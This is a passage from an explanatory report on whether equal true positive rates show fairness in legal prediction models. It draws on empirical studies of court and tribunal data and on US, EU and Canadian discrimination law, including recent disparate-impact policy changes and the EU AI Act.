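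The penalty did not consistently reduce any disparity. Averaged over five training runs and the seven articles with enough cases, the equalized odds difference fell from 21.6 to 19.3 points for gender and rose from 18.5 to 20.3 for ethnicity. However, the penalty made explanations of the model's predictions less reliable. When the researchers kept only the 5% of words that an explanation method ranked as most important, the predicted probabilities changed by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.13 without the penalty. Randomly paired words had much the same effect as opposites. An auditor who inferred a change in fairness from the change in explanations would have been wrong.

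### Missing group data

Court judgments seldom have a separate field for an applicant's gender or ethnicity. Chalkidis and colleagues looked for words such as "he", "Mrs" or "husband" in the facts, but could not identify the applicant's gender in 3,306 of the 9,000 training cases (37%), some of which had several applicants. They still trained the model on these cases, but the scores for men and women exclude cases of unknown gender.

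Leaving out cases in which the text doesn't reveal the applicant's gender can hide a gap in recall. Suppose the Court found violations in the cases of 100 women, and the text reveals the applicant's gender in 63 of them. If the model's recall is 80% in those 63 cases and 50% in the other 37, its recall for all 100 women is 69%. If its recall for men is 80% throughout, the true gap is 11 points, but an audit of only the identified cases would find no gap.

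Inferring gender introduces a different error. Suppose recall is 80% for 1,000 successful men and 60% for 300 successful women, and the software assigns 10% of each to the wrong sex. The group labeled as women then includes 100 men, which raises the measured recall for women to 65%. The measured gap is 14 points, while the true gap is 20. Non-random errors could instead make the gap look larger than it is.

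The groups in El Kacemi and colleagues' study are even harder to interpret. The "gender" group consists of the 931 test documents, out of 1,000, that contain at least one of 40 gendered words, including both "woman" and "man". The study compares these with the 69 documents that contain none of the words. Those 69 may include complaints by companies, such as newspaper publishers, which could help explain why the largest difference on this measure, 59 points, was for Article 10, which protects freedom of expression.

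Their ethnicity group contains 136 documents with words such as "Roma", "Kurdish", "refugee" or "race". A judgment can use the word "race" because it quotes the law. When the researchers used software that recognises the names of ethnic groups, only 59 documents qualified. The penalty made no consistent difference under either definition, but neither establishes who the applicants were.

### Recall for mothers and fathers

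*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) gives enough detail to calculate recall by sex. The study covers 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. A large language model extracted facts from the rulings, such as each parent's request, housing and any history of abuse. A second model used these facts to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both in turn.

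We can treat a child living with a parent as the favourable outcome for that parent. The courts had placed 67% of the children with their mothers, so Zambrano rebalanced the training data to stop the model from favouring the most common outcome. The table gives results for one type of model under two balances of the training data.

| Training data (mother / father / shared) | Recall for mothers | Recall for fathers |
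|---|---|---|
| 34% / 33% / 33% | 1,307 of 1,625 (80%) | 493 of 513 (96%) |
| 40% / 30% / 30% | 1,419 of 1,625 (87%) | 475 of 513 (93%) |

A modest change in the training data cut the gap from 16 points to 5, even though the test rulings had the same mix of outcomes both times. Most of the original gap therefore came from how the researcher trained the model, so that part is not evidence that judges favoured fathers.

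### Phrases that reveal the outcome

Models can also predict outcomes from the way judges write. Zambrano points out that France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, introduces an appellant's argument with one phrase when it rejects the appeal and a shorter one when it overturns the ruling. This may explain why some models have reached 97% or 98% accuracy on that court's decisions.

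Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested how much wording that reveals the outcome matters in predicting UK Employment Tribunal decisions. They used 33,158 claims, each with a short description and a case summary that a language model had written from the judgment. The outcomes were a win, a loss or something else, such as an order for more evidence. One of their models based its predictions on 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model flagged 200 of these phrases, such as "claimant failed to", as likely to reveal the outcome.

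| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model with all phrases | 62.3% |
| Model with only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1% |
| Model trained on all phrases, tested without the flagged ones | 60.9% |
| Model retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.6% |
| Employment law PhD students using the same summaries | about 51% |

A model using only the flagged phrases outperformed the human experts, yet removing those phrases before training lowered performance by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that the texts contain other useful information. Some of it may be clues that the flagging missed. When a law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 of the phrases, the language model's labels matched the professor's on only 53% and the candidate's on 67%. Some flagged phrases may also be harmless, such as "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid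 wages.

These clues can create a recall gap even if the tribunal treats everyone alike. Suppose the summaries reveal the result for 40% of successful men and 20% of successful women. If the model identifies all of those wins and half of the other wins, its recall is 70% for men and 60% for women. The 10-point gap comes entirely from how the summaries describe the cases. If the summaries revealed the result equally often for both sexes, recall would be equal, but part of the model's success would still come from wording that judges chose after deciding.

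### Judges and hearing dates as predictors

*When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025) applied equality of opportunity to models trained on 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. The criterion was chosen partly because it concerns favourable outcomes and fits legal principles. Claimants succeeded in 27% of the cases, but grant rates ranged from 0% to 100% across judges, and across years from 2.5% in 2000 to 40.1% in 2012.

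According to Zambrano's account of the study, the judge's identity and the hearing date were better predictors than legal reasons such as the claimant's credibility or the grounds for persecution. The measure used to rank the predictors tends to favour features with many possible values, so it may exaggerate the importance of judges and dates. But Zambrano also cites an earlier experiment in which a model that used only the judges' surnames predicted European Court outcomes with 65% accuracy, which suggests that judges' identities do matter.

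A model that relies on the judge's identity can satisfy equality of opportunity while the judges discriminate. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 men and 100 women, all with equally strong claims. Both judges grant women's claims half as often as men's. The model predicts a grant for everyone who appears before the lenient judge, whatever their claim.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
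| Grants by the lenient judge | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Grants by the strict judge | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Model's recall | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

Recall is 80% for both sexes, although the model uses no facts about anyone's claim. Recall excludes the 50 women who would have succeeded if they had been men, because their labels are unfavourable.

The Canadian data may have a similar problem. Barale and colleagues examined 592 decisions by six judges, three with high grant rates and three who had refused every claim. In this subset, the model's F1 rose from 89.8% to 93.8%, which Zambrano takes as confirmation that the model had learned the judges' habits. But the researchers had picked judges with extreme records, so the judge's identity was bound to be more informative.

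The allocation of cases is more worrying, because children and LGBTQIA+ claimants went disproportionately to the judges who refused everyone. According to Zambrano, their outcomes were 20% and 54% better, respectively, before the other three judges. Recall in this subset excludes everyone the strict judges refused.

Differences between judges can also have legitimate causes. Some judges may specialise in particular countries or types of claim, and new laws or conflicts can change grant rates over time. Barale and colleagues therefore argue that a model's success in predicting decisions from features such as the judge or the date does not prove that the decisions were unfair. Their sample includes only published decisions, which may over-represent some judges, regions or groups of claimants.

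### Paired tests

A paired test checks directly whether a model uses a protected attribute. The researcher writes two versions of the same case that differ only in that attribute, gives both to the model and compares the answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of whether legal language models are fair and reliable often use such counterfactual analysis.

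For example, a researcher could take 1,000 disability claims and describe each applicant once as a member of A and once as a member of B. Suppose the model grants 60 claims only in the A version and 20 only in the B version. Describing applicants as members of A then raises the grant rate by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 6 points. Because the model's answer changes in 80 cases, the researcher should also run the same version of each claim twice to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

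This test needs no target label, so it avoids treating past decisions as correct. It also isolates the direct effect of group membership, which a recall gap mixes with indirect and spurious effects. The table compares the two methods for three invented models. Each group has 100 entitled applicants, of whom 80 in group A and 50 in group B have a medical report. In group A, all three models grant 90% of claims with a report and 20% of those without.

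| How the model treats B | Recall in A | Recall in B | Change in B's grant rate if the same files say "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as A | 76% | 55% | 0 points |
| 10 points less likely to grant every claim | 76% | 45% | +10 points |
| Grants 62% of claims without a report | 76% | 76% | −21 points |

The paired test finds no unequal treatment in the model that treats both groups alike, although entitled members of B are much less likely to succeed than entitled members of the other group. This happens because the model gives weight to medical reports, a neutral factor that affects the groups unequally. The model that is harsher on B has a recall gap of 31 points, but only 10 points come from using group membership itself. The model that is more lenient towards B has equal recall for both groups, but the paired test detects the unequal treatment.

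Changing only one attribute is difficult in a real legal text. A name can suggest class or religion as well as ethnicity, and other details, such as a home town or a pregnancy, may still reveal the original group. If the model relies on those details instead of the explicit group label, its answer may not change, and the test will miss the discrimination.

In asylum cases, protected attributes may also be legally relevant. Barale and colleagues point out that refugee law protects people who fear persecution for reasons that include race, religion and nationality. Changing a claimant's religion can change whether that person is in danger, so a different answer from the model may be correct. For the same reason, differences in recall between religious groups are hard to interpret.

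A paired test of a model also doesn't directly measure how judges decide, and judges seldom agree to decide the same file twice for researchers. Zambrano describes a substitute that Wang Yuzhong and colleagues developed with Chinese criminal cases. They trained a separate model on the cases from each region, gave all the models the same new cases and measured how much the predicted sentences differed. To check the measure, they raised or lowered the sentences in copies of a dataset by known amounts, and the measure tracked those differences. In real cases, they measured substantial inconsistency between regions. However, the models' predictions can also differ because they were trained on different kinds of cases.

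The same researchers found severe inconsistency by gender, especially for serious crimes. Chalkidis and colleagues used cases from the same project to predict sentence severity, and their model's macro-F1 was 60.3% for male defendants and 60.1% for female defendants. The two findings are compatible because a model can predict sentences equally well for men and women even if courts punish them differently for the same conduct.

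## Legal analysis: what discrimination law asks that the criterion does not

A judge who hears a discrimination claim has to answer several questions, which depend on the legal system and the kind of claim. A gap in true positive rates helps answer only some of them.

| Question for the court | What a recall gap contributes |
|---|---|
| Did the decision-maker mean to treat a group worse? | Weak evidence unless the gap is extreme |
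| Did people in the same position from another group fare better? | Some evidence, if the target label captures what makes two cases alike |
| Did a particular rule cause a disparity? | The size of a disparity, but not its cause |
| Was the rule necessary for a legitimate aim? | Whether the disparity remains among people who merit the decision |
| Would another rule have done less harm? | How many entitled people the other rule would help |
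| Did this applicant get a lawful decision, with reasons? | Nothing |

### Intent and similar cases in US constitutional law

Under the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, someone who challenges a neutral rule or practice must prove that the government acted with a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court established this in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a written police hiring test that Black applicants failed far more often than white applicants. The Court held that an unequal effect is relevant evidence but not enough alone.

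Claimants usually have to compare their treatment with that of people in the same position. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants accused of dealing crack cocaine argued that prosecutors had singled them out by race. They showed that all 24 such cases closed by the local federal defenders' office in one year had Black defendants. The Court required evidence that prosecutors had spared "similarly situated" people of other races, which the defendants did not have.

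*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) connects this test to individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar outcomes. Equality of true positive rates compares people who share a target label, but the law may not regard them as similar. For example, two disability claimants can both be entitled to a benefit although one has a full medical report and the other has almost no evidence. A tribunal that pays only the first has treated different files differently. To show discrimination, a claimant from group B with almost no evidence would need to find someone in group A who succeeded with equally little.

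In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court found even much stronger statistics than a recall gap insufficient. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjustment for 39 non-racial factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against McCleskey 5–4, because the study did not prove that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The majority thought that criminal justice depends on discretion, and that a statistical pattern across many juries and prosecutors is weak evidence about any one of them.

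A pattern can still prove intent if it is extreme enough. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco officials refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants but granted all but one of about 80 applications from others in similar conditions. If every applicant qualified, recall was zero for Chinese applicants and about 99% for everyone else. No legitimate factor could plausibly explain such a gap, whereas several could explain a difference between 80% and 60%.

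Outcome statistics are sometimes the only evidence available. Nguyen and colleagues point out that private companies supply most of the risk tools state governments use, and often treat how the tools work as a trade secret. A defendant may be able to obtain the scores and later outcomes without learning how the tool produced the scores.

### Disparate impact

US law also recognises disparate impact claims, mainly in employment and housing. These are claims against neutral rules that disadvantage a group without justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even without intent to discriminate.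 Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel summarises in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

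Courts usually start with selection rates rather than recall. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose the original figures for the disability tribunal described a hiring test, with "entitled" meaning able to do the job. The test would select 45% of group A and 22.5% of group B, a ratio of 0.5. A perfect test would select 50% and 25%, so it would also fall below the four-fifths threshold, with the same ratio.

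Recall would be 100% in both groups under the perfect test but is 80% and 60% under the actual one, so it distinguishes the two tests. This makes recall useful at the second step, where the employer has to connect the test to the work. It is also useful at the third step if the worker can point to another test that selects more of the capable people in B without selecting more people who cannot do the job.

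The worker must also identify the practice responsible. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court refused to infer a violation from the racial make-up of different jobs at a salmon cannery alone. A tribunal's overall recall gap likewise doesn't show which practice is responsible, since it could come from a rule about evidence, the way officials judge credibility or the allocation of cases. The 1991 statute makes an exception for decision processes whose elements cannot be separated, which could matter for software that combines hundreds of features in one score.

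Equal overall rates are not a defence to a discrimination claim. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates overall. The Court held that Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue, because the statute protects individuals as well as groups. The same reasoning would apply to the asylum tribunal that had 70% recall in both groups but treated documented members of B worse.

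### Disparate impact since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order told agencies to give enforcement of this liability low priority and to begin repealing the regulations that impose it. It could not repeal a statute, so its effect on each rule depends on whether the rule comes from a statute or a regulation.

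Disparate impact was most vulnerable under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers state courts, benefits agencies and other bodies that receive federal money. The statute prohibits only intentional discrimination by race, colour or national origin, and agencies had added disparate impact through regulations. Private claimants have been unable to enforce those regulations in court since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules on 10 December 2025. The departments of Transportation, the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture have since done the same, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The Education Department followed in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department has also done so, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates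 Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

The federal government is therefore unlikely to take enforcement action against a state tribunal over an unintended recall gap. Programmes that federal agencies run themselves, such as the immigration courts, were never subject to Title VI. The Justice Department still accepts data on unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination, so a recall gap can help to show intent.

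Workers can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII. But the Office of Legal Counsel argued in a June 2026 opinion that the Constitution allows liability only where an unequal effect strongly suggests intent, and that courts should presume hiring tests are job-related. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports objections from former employment officials, who argue that this presumption contradicts the statute and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The statute does require the employer to show that a test is job-related, which is hard to reconcile with presuming it. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts.

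The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, also plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to Ogletree Deakins, its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its own disparate-impact rule. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* notes that disparate-impact protection under the Fair Housing Act would survive, since the Supreme Court recognised it in 2015, but would become harder to enforce. States can also apply their own laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, as Smith reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

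### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

In EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Once a claimant shows such a disadvantage, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell explain in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. The defendant can deny the disadvantage or offer an objective justification, which requires a legitimate aim and necessary and proportionate means. For example, a fire service can justify a physical test on safety grounds even if more women than men fail it.

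The EU's Court of Justice applied these ideas in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district but at a normal height elsewhere, and said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin. Otherwise, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, and the national court would have to consider whether the company could protect its meters in a less harmful way.

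European courts give statistics more weight than the US Supreme Court did in *McCleskey*. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered figures from Ostrava, where a Roma child was about 27 times as likely as another child to attend a special school for pupils with learning difficulties. The Court accepted that this disparity was enough to shift the burden of proof to the government, even without proof of intent. The government relied on psychological tests, but the Court doubted that the tests were fair to Roma children and found a violation.

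### Whether the criterion preserves bias

Wachter and colleagues argue that equality of opportunity fits poorly with law meant to reduce existing inequality. They call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every target label, always satisfies it. Equality of opportunity, equalized odds and calibration all have this property, while demographic parity does not. If discrimination has shaped the labels, a classifier can reproduce that discrimination completely and still satisfy equality of opportunity.

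The Czech schools case shows that a classifier can have equal true positive rates and still discriminate. Suppose software had placed every child according to the psychological test, and an auditor had used the test results as the target label. The true positive rate would have been 100% for both Roma children and other children, even though the Court found the same placements discriminatory.

Wachter and colleagues argue that an organisation creates a legal risk if it bases decisions on such a metric when it knows of unjustified inequality, and that it should prepare an objective justification in advance. They do not say that using such metrics is illegal, but they recommend metrics that require the organisation to choose openly which disparities to accept.

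Wachter and colleagues' argument is strongest when the labels come from past decisions, such as the judges' bail rulings in Cook County, and weaker when the labels record later events. Whether a defendant came back to court is a fact about the defendant, and a model that predicts it perfectly doesn't copy any official's prejudice. Wachter and colleagues accept that error-rate metrics are sufficient when the true labels are known exactly, giving a biopsy result as an example.

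Many later events are harder to classify because social conditions help cause them. Suppose 10 of 100 defendants in group A and 25 of 100 in group B would miss court if released, and that 15 of those in B would miss it only because they cannot afford the journey. A court with perfect predictions would release 90 people from A and 75 from B, with 100% recall in both groups. Every label is accurate, but those 15 people would stay in jail because they cannot afford to travel. A court considering indirect discrimination could ask why nobody paid their fares. Recall leaves these people out because it is calculated only over people with a favourable label.

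Wachter and colleagues instead favour conditional demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions among people who match on a chosen factor, such as salary. They observe that equalized odds has the same form, with the target label as the chosen factor. The disagreement is therefore about when a decision-maker can justify comparing only people with the same label.

A tribunal has a good justification if the label is legal entitlement, since the legislature has told it to pay people who are entitled and nobody else. Someone who objects to how the law defines entitlement, for example to the work requirement discussed earlier, has to challenge the legislation. Overall grant rates would be better evidence for that challenge than recall.

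### A documents requirement in asylum cases

The second asylum tribunal described earlier accepts 90% of entitled people with identity documents and 50% of those without. Recall is 82% in group A and 58% in group B, because far fewer members of B have documents. Suppose A and B are ethnic groups, and the tribunal decides this way because an official rule gives documents great weight.

Whether that rule is legal depends on facts that the recall figures don't include. The table gives the likely outcome of a discrimination claim under three sets of facts, all with the same 24-point gap.

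| Facts | US equal protection claim | Claim under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Officials need documents to detect false identities, accept good explanations for missing ones and have no better method | Fails, because there is no discriminatory purpose | Probably fails, because the rule is justified |
| Specialist interviews would detect false identities just as well | Fails for the same reason | Probably succeeds, because the rule is unnecessary |
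| Officials adopted the rule to keep out members of B | Could succeed, though courts defer heavily to the government on immigration | Succeeds as direct discrimination |

The EU claim would rest mainly on Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin. The EU's racial equality directive does not apply to the conditions under which people from outside the EU may enter and stay.

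Recall is most useful in the second case. Suppose interviews would raise the acceptance rate for entitled people without documents from 50% to 85%. The tribunal would accept seven more entitled people in A and 28 more in B, which would raise recall to 89% in A and 86% in B and shrink the gap from 24 points to three. A court would also need to know whether interviews let through more people with false identities, which recall does not measure.

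An asylum applicant may not need a discrimination claim to challenge a refusal. US asylum law allows officials to demand supporting evidence from credible applicants unless they don't have it and cannot reasonably obtain it. EU law likewise excuses missing documents if the applicant has made a genuine effort, explained why they are missing and given a coherent and plausible account. If the government persecuting members of B won't issue them passports, denying asylum only because an applicant has no passport could be unlawful even if it happened equally often in both groups.

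### Reasons for each decision

Many legal systems require officials to explain adverse decisions. EU asylum law requires authorities that reject an application to state their reasons in fact and in law. In the United States, a federal judge who orders detention before trial must give written findings and reasons. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that an official who ends someone's welfare payments after a hearing should state their reasons and the evidence they relied on.

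A true positive rate cannot serve as a lawful reason for refusing a claim. An applicant who learns that the tribunal accepts 80% of entitled people in every group still doesn't know why it refused her, so she cannot correct a mistake about her medical history or argue on appeal that the tribunal misread the law. A tribunal that drew lots to grant eight claims in ten would, on average, have a true positive rate of 80% in every group and satisfy equalized odds and demographic parity, but it could not give a lawful reason for any of its refusals.

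The Wisconsin Supreme Court set a similar limit in *State v. Loomis* (2016), after a judge considered a COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis. The court allowed judges to consider the score but not to let it determine the sentence, and required them to explain which other factors independently supported their decision. COMPAS scores are based on group data, so judges would still have this duty even if the tool had equal error rates.

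### Thresholds that differ by race or sex

Equalizing recall in the Broward County data meant detaining white defendants whose risk was above 17%, but Black defendants only if their risk was above 31%. A US court that set such thresholds would be classifying people by race, so it would have to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that the policy was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

The Supreme Court applied this test in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) and struck down race-conscious admissions at two universities. It objected that the universities' aims were too vague to measure, that race counted against some applicants and that the programmes had no logical end point. Equal recall is measurable, but the lower threshold for white defendants would still count their race against them. The Court has accepted the use of race to remedy specific, identified discrimination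 that broke the law, but a gap in error rates alone does not establish such discrimination.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a related case under Title VII, New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the successful candidates, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Title VII also expressly forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex.

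Supporters of group-aware correction reply that it can remove unequal treatment, as it did at the X-ray tribunal. But the same correction introduced unequal treatment at the exposure tribunal, which had identical statistics. Error rates alone therefore couldn't supply the strong basis in evidence that *Ricci* requires, and a tribunal would need evidence of how it had produced its scores.

A tool that ignores race can also misjudge a group that police stop more often, because a feature such as an arrest may predict reoffending less well for that group. Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that using race to decide how much weight to give other features is not always unlawful disparate treatment. In the same year, Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie proposed that developers include race when training a model, so that other features do not act as proxies for it. Developers would then enter the same value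 for race for everyone when the model makes predictions. This would avoid different thresholds but would not guarantee equal recall. Both proposals came before the Harvard ruling, and their legal position is less secure now.

Changes made before anyone receives a score are easier to defend. The majority in *Ricci* said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to all races. A tribunal could similarly collect better medical evidence for everyone after discovering that recall was low in B. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites, among other authorities, Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case.

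US courts apply a somewhat less strict test to classifications by sex. COMPAS scored men and women differently, and in *Loomis* the Wisconsin court accepted this because it made the predictions more accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use reliable statistics to charge men and women different premiums. EU law permits some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but the Court has rejected automatic preferences for less qualified candidates, and it might reject a lower threshold for one group for the same reason.

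### A tool's validity for one group

Canadian law offers a way to challenge a tool without proving discrimination. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five tools the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure its information about prisoners was accurate. The service had known for years about concerns that the tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners, but had not properly investigated.

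Ewert did not have to show that the tools were wrong about him or about Indigenous people in general. The duty put the burden of uncertainty on the prison service, just as Hardt and colleagues hoped their criterion would put it on the decision maker. But Ewert's separate claim under the constitutional guarantee of equality failed because he had not proved that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.

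Recall by group would be relevant to such a claim but would not settle it. Suppose Indigenous prisoners who would not reoffend received low-risk ratings less often than other prisoners who would not reoffend. The tools might be overestimating Indigenous prisoners' risk, or a valid tool might be applying the same threshold to groups with different distributions of risk. A calibration test checks for overestimation more directly. Any bias in the records of reoffending would affect both tests.

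### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. This category excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments. Systems that help officials examine asylum applications or decide who qualifies for public benefits are also high-risk.

Providers of these systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Under strict conditions, the Act lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. Calculating true positive rates by ethnic group requires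 such data. Providers must also document how accurate the system is for specific groups where this is relevant, which could include their true positive rates.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act does not specify equality of opportunity or any other fairness criterion, and it sets no maximum gap between groups. A provider that finds a 20-point recall gap will still have to consult discrimination law to determine whether the gap is unlawful.
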